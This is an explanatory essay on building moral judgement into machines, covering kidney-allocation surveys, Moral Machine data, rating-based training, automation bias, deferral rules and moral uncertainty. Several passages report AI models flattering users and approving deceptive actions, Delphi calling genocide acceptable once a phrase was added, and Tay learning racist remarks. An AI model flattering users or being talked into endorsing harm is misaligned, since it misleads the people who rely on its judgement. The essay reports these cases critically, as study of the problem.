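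The visitors were volunteers, so they didn't represent their countries. The scenarios also gave them information that a real car wouldn't have. A car can't tell an executive from a homeless person, and it rarely knows for certain who will die. The popular preference for saving the young conflicted with the advice of a German transport ministry ethics commission, which in 2017 had ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age. *How does the method change what we measure?* argues that such surveys can show where people's intuitions conflict with regulations, but aren't meant as a blueprint for cars. Some researchers now combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement, which *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" methodology.

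Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned the Moral Machine data into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They fitted a model to each voter's answers, averaged the models' weights to get a single model, and used it to predict how the voters would rank the options in a new dilemma. A voting rule then picked the winner. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so the researchers looked for an option that every reasonable rule would accept.

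They say that option X swap-dominates option Y if, for every ranking with X above Y, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with X and Y exchanged. With the kinds of model they used, one option swap-dominates all the others, and it wins or ties for first place under every common voting rule. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reached the same winner with other definitions of dominance, including simple majority preference. It left open whether voters could manipulate the result by lying about their preferences. Neither proof shows whether the voters are right. A dozen or so answers also provide very little evidence about any one voter's weights.

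Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave people's answers a smaller role in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). A kidney exchange often has several ways to arrange the greatest possible number of transplants. Their program uses weights from a public survey only to choose between those arrangements, so the public's opinions never reduce the number of transplants. This limit is sensible, but a patient the public ranks low, such as a heavy drinker, could be passed over repeatedly.

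In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 1.7 million of people's judgements about everyday situations, written in ordinary English rather than with a fixed list of features. Human checkers accepted about 92% of its answers to new questions. It labelled helping a friend as good and helping a friend spread fake news as bad. But when the institute put Delphi online, users found that it answered that genocide was acceptable if they added that it made everybody happy. The developers updated the model and warned people not to take its answers as advice. In 2025 they published a fuller account, which reports the model's biases as well as its accuracy.

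### The same question on another day

Surveys like these usually ask each question once, on the assumption that the person would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption with two kidney surveys. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable.

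In the larger survey, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people. They chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. A stability score of 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the score counts whichever patient the person chose more often. It therefore can't fall below 50%, and somebody who flipped a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

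People seem to give inconsistent answers mostly when the choice is close. Their answers were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since participants had to confirm each choice, went back to change it less than 2% of the time, and took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones.

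Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only a little more than the 73% for models of two different people. More than half of this apparent inconsistency within a person could come from fitting models to so few answers, because in the same test, models of an artificial chooser that followed a fixed rule perfectly agreed with one another only 89% of the time.

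People's inconsistency on close calls is a problem for designers, because those choices reveal the most about a person's weights. A volunteer's preference for 20 years over 1 year reveals little about how much weight she gives to fear. Researchers can use active learning, in which a program picks the question likely to be most informative, but people may answer those questions least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) recommends checking how much people's answers vary, and whether the assumed model of their preferences fits, before relying on active learning.

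Even experts' answers depend on the order of the questions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that hundreds of professional philosophers judged familiar dilemmas differently depending on which they saw first. For example, people who have just read about pushing the man off the bridge tend to be less willing to switch the train. The philosophers were as susceptible as other academics and the general public, and the order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise on the specific problem reduced the effect.

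### "I can't decide"

Most surveys make people choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to. They put 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney to two groups of about 60 people each. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also flip a coin.

People who could choose a coin flip did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%. The language models in Penn State's kidney comparison, led by Hadi Hosseini, hardly ever did. In the group without the coin option, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes. Ignoring the coin flips in the other group gives 89%, and splitting them equally between the patients gives 77%, so neither method reproduces the 83%. People who would have flipped a coin therefore don't simply pick at random when they have to choose, and a designer can't tell from the coin flips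 alone how they would have voted.

Letting voters decline to choose can change who wins. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everybody has to choose. When voters can decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Splitting the undecided votes equally makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5.

People may be undecided because the patients seem almost equal, because both seem to deserve the kidney, or because each is better in some respect. In a larger survey, the researchers fitted several such explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. Near-equality best explained the answers of 29 people, and both patients being deserving enough best explained those of 22. No single explanation suited everybody, but the best explanation for each person is uncertain because each gave only 20 answers.

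Forced choices can also make a trivial difference look important. Participants who had to choose between a patient who drank three times a week and an otherwise identical one who drank four times overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. Most preferred to flip a coin when they could. If 95% of forced choices went to the lighter drinker, the Bradley–Terry formula would make one weekly drink worth 3 points, or 15 years of life at the volunteer's weights. Her answers about other pairs would lower the figure, but the formula cannot represent a tiny reason that people consistently use to break ties.

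### What a weighted sum leaves out

Even if people's answers are stable, the researchers may have assumed the wrong formula. Keswani and colleagues asked their 20 participants to choose between patients in three pairs and explain their choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express.

For example, some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One participant, comparing one child losing a parent with two, said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A weighted sum counts the second child exactly as much as the first. Some participants ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because they had learned that patients typically survive five to ten years on dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed.

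The value of one feature can also depend on another. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if either the dependents or the patient were young. Another chose a patient who would gain 10 years over one who would gain 20, because 10 years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". For that participant, a year of life was worth more if the patient had a child, so no single weight for years could describe the choice.

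People can also reach the same weight for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because they expected the new kidney to fail, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. The first reason is weaker for a patient who stopped drinking five years ago, because her new kidney is more likely to last, but the second still applies. A machine given only the weight can't determine which reason should apply to her.

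Designers can add terms for thresholds and combinations, or use a neural network, which may predict choices better. But Keswani and colleagues doubt that people would trust a network that processes cases so differently from the way they do. Interviews with twenty people also can't show how common each rule is, and people don't always explain accurately how they decided. Participants sometimes confused describing their own method with recommending a policy.

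### Predicting one's own feelings

Asking people how they feel now avoids most of these problems, though a patient can exaggerate a fear score even more easily than fake a frightened face. Asking how they would feel is riskier, because the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who call such predictions affective forecasting, have found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them.

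In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused a permanent job. The academics expected refusal to make them much less happy. But people whose universities had refused them in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had got the job. Wilson and Gilbert think people forget how much else will happen in their lives, and underestimate how well they will come to terms with bad news.

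In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people a handheld device that asked about their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were similar, but healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much less happy. A hospital that set a moral machine's weights by asking only healthy people how bad dialysis is would therefore set them too high. But Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2008 that patients also make mistakes. Those waiting for a kidney overestimated how much a transplant would improve their lives.

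Some of the apparent error may come from the questions. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people asked how they will feel about an event often predict how they will feel when thinking about it, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this. Either way, a hospital can avoid some of the problem by asking current dialysis patients about their lives and comparing their answers with those of people who have already had a transplant.

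### When people disagree

If the volunteers disagree, the designer has to choose how to combine their views. Suppose 60 of 100 people think B's fear should count for nothing, and the other 40 think it should count for 16 years. If the child doesn't count, A leads by 6 years, so a vote gives A the kidney by 60 to 40. Averaging the weights instead makes B's fear worth 6.4 years, which is more than A's lead, so B gets the kidney.

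Averaging gives more influence to people with extreme weights, and it requires comparing one person's scale with another's. Voting ignores how strongly the minority feels, so a group that is always outvoted never affects the result. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman has the program draw its weights at random from the range of views people hold. In this example, B would have a 40% chance. This gives minority views some influence, but two patients with identical files could get different decisions on the same day.

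Asking people also requires deciding whose views to include. The Moral Machine's visitors in East Asian countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young than visitors in Europe and North America did. If a car company pooled all the answers, the countries with the most internet users could dominate. If it used separate weights for each country, a car would change its priorities when it crossed a border.

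### Training on ratings

Developers of language models also use people's choices, on a much larger scale. They show raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula for this, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

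Training on people's ratings rewards whatever raters like, including agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply supporting their mistake to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

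Flattery is particularly harmful in moral advice because the person asking is often one side of a dispute. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering model more highly, so training on their ratings would make the problem worse.

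People rating moral judgements respond to style and to who they think the author is, as well as to the reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues showed American adults ten pairs of moral judgements without telling them that a language model had written one of each pair. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that participants rated the AI's answers as fairer, more intelligent and more virtuous. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes this preference to style. If that is right, the raters were partly judging how well the answers were written.

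People react differently to a justification when they suspect a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 230 people read justifications for decisions in 60 scenarios, some of them moral dilemmas. People had written some of the justifications, and older GPT-3.5 models had written the rest. The readers guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. Before the researchers disguised any of the AI's writing, readers guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other, helped by clues such as length and a lack of typing errors.

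In emotional dilemmas, such as whether to push the man off the bridge, readers agreed with the AI's justifications more than with people's. But overall they agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. One of the three researchers works at Google DeepMind, which lists the study among its publications.

Readers were guessing whether a machine wrote each justification, so they might have guessed that one did because they already disliked the justification. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes stronger evidence of a prejudice against AI, from four studies with over 2,600 participants. People trusted a human adviser more than an AI even when both gave the same advice, particularly when the AI recommended harming a few people for the greater good. A developer can remove this prejudice from ratings by hiding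 the author from raters, but the raters may still reward polished writing.

### The overseer who always agrees

It may seem safest for a machine only to recommend and a person to decide. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, of whom 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys and 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight. This oversight is useful only if the overseer sometimes disagrees with the machine for good reasons.

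Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

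Overseers in a kidney program might do even worse, because nobody can show a doctor that she weighed fear wrongly, whereas a radiologist may later learn that a patient had cancer after all. If a program makes a bad recommendation in 50 of 1,000 cases and the overseers notice 10 of them, the other 40 still go through with a doctor's signature. People may then blame the doctor because she signed, even though she had little practical chance of noticing the mistake.

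Overseers may also agree with a machine because doing so is a relief. One person Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math" and following its answer without guilt. But guilt might make an overseer look at a file again.

People defer to moral advice from AI, but not blindly (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). A hospital can encourage independent judgement by having doctors record their own decision before they see the program's. Before any real patient depends on the program's recommendations, the hospital can also include a few that it knows are wrong and check whether anyone objects.

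### Better ways to ask

Several of these faults have partial remedies. The hospital can ask people the same question on different days. If a volunteer gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the majority of three answers will match her usual one about 95% of the time. If somebody is evenly split, repeating the question reveals the split but doesn't resolve it. Boerstler and colleagues think a single survey may be enough when the choices are clear or little is at stake, but not for a policy on who gets a kidney. The hospital can also shuffle the questions for each person, so that one order doesn't push everybody's answers in the same direction.

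Researchers can let survey respondents say they are undecided and ask them why. A lottery may be fair if respondents think the patients have equal claims, but if they need more information, the hospital should look for it rather than flip a coin. Six of the 20 interview participants expressed uncertainty, and some said more details about the patients might change their minds.

Discussion can improve answers too. Four participants changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then realised they might indicate how good the patient's life would be. That looks like learning, and a survey that recorded only the first answer would have missed it. But the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had spent years thinking about moral problems and still showed order effects, so reflection doesn't remove every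 bias.

Discussion doesn't guarantee good standards either. In the early 1960s, a hospital in Seattle had far more kidney patients than dialysis machines, and a committee of seven, most of them with no medical training, decided who would be treated. They knew a good deal about each applicant and discussed each case. In 1962 *Life* magazine reported that they had considered income, marriage and churchgoing. The article caused an outcry, partly because the committee seemed to be choosing people like themselves.

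The hospital could give more of a say to the people its decisions affect. Most of the surveys in this section asked people who weren't waiting for a kidney and had never been on dialysis. Patients know more about the illness, but they also have interests to protect. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to imagine a driverless car's dilemma as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants tended to favour whichever action protected them, even when it clearly meant more deaths, although this tendency weakened as the number of lives grew.

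A hospital can reduce this problem by asking patients about general rules before any of them knows who will compete for which kidney. A patient who might later be A or B has some reason to think about both. Even then, a 70-year-old can guess that a rule based on years of life will count against him. Some of the people affected also can't answer. Patient B's young child could lose a parent but can't fill in a survey, so an adult has to speak for the child.

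## Choosing between ignoring, modelling and asking

A hospital will make mistakes whether it ignores patient B's fear, reads it with a camera or asks somebody about it. A designer can compare these options by the likely size of the mistakes. The model below uses invented numbers, only as an illustration, and assumes that we can convert feelings into years of life.

### How large is each error?

Let e be the true difference that feelings make between two options. In the kidney case, e is positive if feelings favour patient B and negative if they favour patient A. Before measuring anything, the designer doesn't expect feelings to favour either patient, so e has a mean of 0. Its variance (the average of its square) is s², so s is roughly the typical size of the difference. Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more.

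A machine that ignores feelings treats e as 0. Its error is e itself, so its expected squared error is s².

A machine that models feelings gets a reading r = e + n, where n is noise. Suppose the noise is unrelated to e and has mean 0 (so the reading is unbiased) and variance t². If the machine uses r as its estimate of e, its error is n and its expected squared error is t². It therefore does worse than a machine that ignores feelings whenever t exceeds s.

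The machine can also discount the reading by multiplying it by a number k between 0 and 1. Its error is then:

kr − e = kn − (1 − k)e

When we square this and take the average, the term containing both n and e disappears, because they are unrelated:

expected squared error = k²t² + (1 − k)²s²

A high k lets in more of the noise, and a low k throws away more of the real difference. To find the best k, we set the derivative to zero, which gives 2kt² − 2(1 − k)s² = 0, and so:

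k = s²/(s² + t²)

With this k, the expected squared error is s²t²/(s² + t²), which is smaller than both s² and t². If s is 8 years, the errors are:

| Noise (t) | Ignoring feelings | Reading at face value | Best k | Discounted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 64 | 16 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 8 years | 64 | 64 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 16 years | 64 | 256 | 0.2 | 51.2 |

The discounted reading always does best here, but only because the designer knows how noisy it is. Suppose tests on posed photographs suggest that t is 4, so the designer sets k at 0.8, but t is really 16 for frightened patients in a ward. The expected squared error is then 0.64 × 256 + 0.04 × 64 = 166.4, which is 2.6 times the error from ignoring feelings.

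The designer needs only a rough estimate of the reliability, because the formula implies that an unbiased reading beats ignoring feelings as long as k is less than twice its best value. A designer who is unsure should therefore discount the reading heavily, and one who has no idea how reliable the software is can't be confident that using it is better than ignoring feelings.

### The kidney case solved

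Patient A leads by 6 years. Suppose the reading favours B by 10 years and s is 8. A machine that ignores feelings chooses A, and one that takes the reading at face value chooses B. If the machine discounts the reading, its choice depends on the quality of the reading:

| Quality of the reading | k | Estimate of e | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (t = 8) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | A |
| More accurate (t = 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | B |
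| t = 4, but overstates B's side by 5 years | 0.8 | 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4 | A |

The last row shows why bias is a different problem from noise. The hospital can reduce noise by averaging several readings, but the average will still be 5 years too high until somebody discovers the bias and subtracts it. A designer who hasn't tested the software on patients of B's age may give her the kidney without knowing anything is wrong.

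### What an answer is worth

The hospital could also ask a person before deciding. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses an example to explain how to value an answer. Jonny, an ice cream seller, can rent a beach stall for $10. If it's sunny, he will sell 50 cones at a profit of $1 each, and if it rains, he will sell none. With a 50% chance of rain, renting the stall is worth 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15 on average, so he should rent it. A perfect forecast would be worth $5, because it would save him $10 on the half of occasions when it rains and wouldn't change his decision when it's sunny.

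The value of an answer is therefore the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. In the kidney case, if e and the noise both follow bell curves, the possible values of e after the reading are spread around the machine's estimate with variance s²t²/(s² + t²).

With the noisy reading, the estimate of e is 5 years, with a standard deviation of √32, or 5.66 years. The machine would choose A. There is a 43% chance that the true e is above 6, in which case a machine given a perfect answer would switch the kidney to B and gain 4.17 years on average. A perfect answer would therefore add an expected 0.43 × 4.17, or about 1.8 years.

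With the more accurate reading, the estimate is 8 years and the standard deviation is √12.8, or 3.58 years, so the machine would choose B. There is a 29% chance that e is below 6, in which case switching to A would gain 2.24 years on average. The answer is therefore worth 0.29 × 2.24, or about 0.65 years.

Both results come from one formula:

value of a perfect answer = σφ(g/σ) − g(1 − Φ(g/σ))

Here σ is the standard deviation, g is the gap between the estimate and A's 6-year lead, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The noisy reading gives 5.66 × 0.393 − 1 × 0.430 = 1.79, and the more accurate one gives 3.58 × 0.341 − 2 × 0.288 = 0.645.

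If the patient who gets the kidney loses one year because of the delay, the hospital should ask when the reading is noisy, but not when it is more accurate. If the patient loses less than about seven months, the hospital should ask in both cases.

No real person can give a perfect answer, because they would have to know both how frightened B is and how many years her fear should count for. Suppose a doctor's answers are unbiased but have a standard error of 6 years. By the same method, an answer is worth about 1.1 years after the noisy reading and 0.13 years after the more accurate one. This is less than a perfect answer is worth because the doctor will sometimes be wrong. The hospital therefore has to discount the answer too, and the answer changes the decision less often. In the ice cream example, a forecast that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.50, half as much as a perfect one.

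A fallible answer can even be worth nothing. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation with $10 million that must choose between malaria prevention and campaigns for cage-free hens. Its leader is 99% sure that cage-free conditions have no moral value, but if she is wrong, the campaigns would be a far better use of the money. If studying the philosophical literature gives her the right answer 90% of the time, it is worth $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever answer she found.

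### When to hand a case to a person

A simpler rule is to defer whenever the machine's confidence is low. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this rule in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. If p is the chance that the machine is wrong, L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of asking, the machine should defer when:

p × L > c

If a mistake loses 10 years and asking a doctor loses 1, the machine should defer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. In the kidney case that chance is 43% with the noisy reading and 29% with the more accurate one, so it would defer both times. But this assumes the doctor is always right. If the doctor is wrong 15% of the time, deferring loses 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 years on average, so the threshold rises to 25%. The machine would still defer in both cases, though only narrowly with the more accurate reading.

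The rule uses one figure for L, so it treats every mistake as equally bad. The earlier calculation is more careful, since it allows for mistakes that would shorten a life by only a few weeks.

The rule also depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. When it is 90% confident, it should be right about 90% of the time. A hospital can check this for estimates of fear by asking patients how they feel, but it has no similar way to check it for judgments about who should get the kidney.

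Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, propose a different trigger. They want any system that takes over decisions normally made by a group, such as a jury or a team of doctors, to have a "notification state" that brings in a board of human overseers when conflicts arise. This would catch cases that a confidence threshold misses, such as when a machine is certain about both A's 6-year lead and B's terror but the two still conflict. Similarly, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, in a paper with Poulsen and colleagues, recommend that people stay involved when there is no agreement about the ethics. Ben Byford, a co-author, replies that waiting for a person is often impractical. A driverless car, for example, has no time to wake its passenger before a crash.

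Putting a person and a machine together doesn't reliably improve decisions. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. In nearly all these experiments, though, the person decided after seeing the AI's suggestion, rather than the two dividing the cases between them.

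A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening came closer to deferral. A program gave each X-ray a risk score, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk X-rays while two read the high-risk ones. The researchers reported in 2025 that this method found 29% more cancers than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every X-ray, with 44% less reading. This is encouraging evidence for concentrating human attention where it is most useful. But a radiologist still looked at every X-ray, and no test like a biopsy can confirm a kidney program's decisions.

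### Errors the model hides

The model compares two patients, but a real program may choose among many. Suppose fear should count equally for 100 patients, and the camera reads each one with a noise of 4 years. On average, the highest reading will be about 10 years too high, because the program picks the patient with the largest upward error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Discounting corrects it if the designer has the right k for every patient. If the software is noisier for older patients and the designer uses the same k for everybody, older patients will appear too often at both the top and the bottom of the list.

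The model also treats the machine's errors and the doctor's errors as unrelated, but a machine that learned from people may make the same mistakes they do. Seeamber and Badea give the extreme example of Tay, a chatbot that learned racist remarks from Twitter users who set out to corrupt it. Ordinary data can cause subtler problems. In a 2024 study, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People were slightly biased, answering "sad" 53% of the time when the right figure was 50%. An AI trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. Other people who then worked with this AI became more biased.

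If a hospital trains its software on doctors' ratings of fear and then asks a doctor to check the results, she may agree because she makes the same mistake. Her answer is then worth less than the calculation suggests. The patient's report would be a better check, since the software didn't learn from it, though B has a reason to exaggerate.

### Uncertainty about whether fear should count

Perhaps fear doesn't belong on the same scale as years of life. A hospital might know exactly how frightened B is and still be unsure whether fear should affect who gets a kidney. MacAskill and colleagues call this moral uncertainty.

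One response is to act on whichever moral theory you find most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that the answer then depends on how you count theories. In one of their examples, Sophie is 60% confident in utilitarianism, under which she should kill one person to save ten, and 40% confident in a theory that forbids it. If she acts on the more likely theory, she kills. She then realises that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the most likely of the three, so she doesn't kill, although she still should under both versions of utilitarianism.

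She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right, but that ignores how bad a mistake would be. In another example, Susan is 50% confident that the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view of chimpanzee welfare and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both views. It seems the best choice, even though Susan is certain that it's wrong.

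MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is how strong the reasons for choosing it are. You multiply this by your confidence in the theory and add up the results:

C(a) = p₁c₁(a) + p₂c₂(a) + …

Here p₁ is your confidence in theory 1, and c₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to that theory.

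Take the more accurate reading, which gave an estimate of 8 years in B's favour. Suppose the hospital is 70% confident that fear should count and 30% confident that it shouldn't. If fear counts, B is ahead by 8 − 6 = 2 years, and if it doesn't, she is behind by 6. Her expected lead is:

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4

The kidney goes to A, although the hospital thinks fear probably should count. B would win only if its confidence were above 75%.

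This assumes that both theories give a year of life the same importance. If the theory that counts fear treated the whole decision as one and a half times as important, B's expected lead would be 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 6 = +0.3, and she would get the kidney. The same problem arose with Ann and Bob, whose utilities had no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons are often possible, but admit that they can be controversial. For example, someone who normally thinks killing is 1,000 times worse than letting die might consider a theory that treats them as equally bad. Under that theory, either letting someone die is much worse than they thought, or killing is much less bad, and the formula gives very different advice in each case. When two theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling them so that their values vary by the same amount.

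An extreme theory can also dominate the sum. If the hospital were only 1% confident in a theory on which B's fear should count for 1,000 years, that theory alone would add almost 10 years to her side.

Still, the method shows how much thinking about the moral question could be worth. If the hospital found out for certain whether fear should count, it would have a 70% chance of switching to B and gaining 2 years, so the answer would be worth 1.4 years for this one kidney. It could also use the answer for every later patient, whereas a better reading of B's fear helps only with B. MacAskill and colleagues complain that foundations and governments almost never spend money on such moral questions. Research won't give the hospital certainty, but a year of careful discussion might well be a better use of money than a more sensitive camera.

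### Should machines make these decisions?

Even a good estimate and a good rule for combining it with other considerations wouldn't show that a machine should make the decision. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that nobody has given an adequate reason to build machines that reason about morality for themselves. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works with vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its results to a human operator, who decides what to do.

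If the worry is that machines will hurt people, van Wynsberghe and Robbins think we need safe machines rather than moral ones. Lifts, for example, have sensors that stop the doors closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards over their blades. Where a machine is too complex to predict, we can restrict where it operates. Calling a machine "moral" may also mislead people into thinking that it cares about them.

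Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they think safety isn't enough in three kinds of situation: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine. A machine might then need to make a moral decision, but only if leaving it to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Their main example is a driverless car that can't avoid hitting somebody. Robbins has suggested keeping such cars in zones without pedestrians or human drivers, but Formosa and Ryan reply that this could lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers outside those zones.

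Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that the car faces its split-second choice only because people decided to put it on the road. They doubt that the car would be a moral agent, since it can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself. But they agree with Formosa and Ryan that the right policy depends on the context.

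Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that machines could be better moral judges than people. They say that calling a machine better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers don't agree on one. They add that moral judgement may require emotions, which machines lack. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car could take moral considerations into account when a human driver could only react by instinct, and that this would be an improvement whether or not there are objective moral truths. They suspect that emotions are only one way of making good decisions. Their reply about the car is only partly convincing, because a machine that quickly considers the wrong things is no better than a driver's instinct.

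The most practical objection is that people may lose their moral skills if machines do their moral reasoning for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins follow Aristotle in thinking that practising moral judgement is part of a good life. Formosa and Ryan accept the danger but think we would still get plenty of practice in our relationships and in deciding how to live. That may be true of people in general, but a transplant doctor who has followed a program's ranking for ten years needs practice at this kind of decision to notice when the program is wrong. The hospital would have to keep giving her cases to decide without it.

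Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, while research continues. Formosa and Ryan think developers should keep working on them, cautiously and in suitable contexts. Their argument for the car doesn't apply to the kidney case, because a donated kidney usually keeps for a day or more, long enough to ask somebody. By their own test, a person could make the final decision with the machine as an adviser.

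In practice, advising can be hard to separate from deciding. In the United States, a national computer system already ranks patients for each donated kidney. People chose what its formula counts and published it, and a transplant team can refuse a kidney, but the ranking largely determines who is offered it first.
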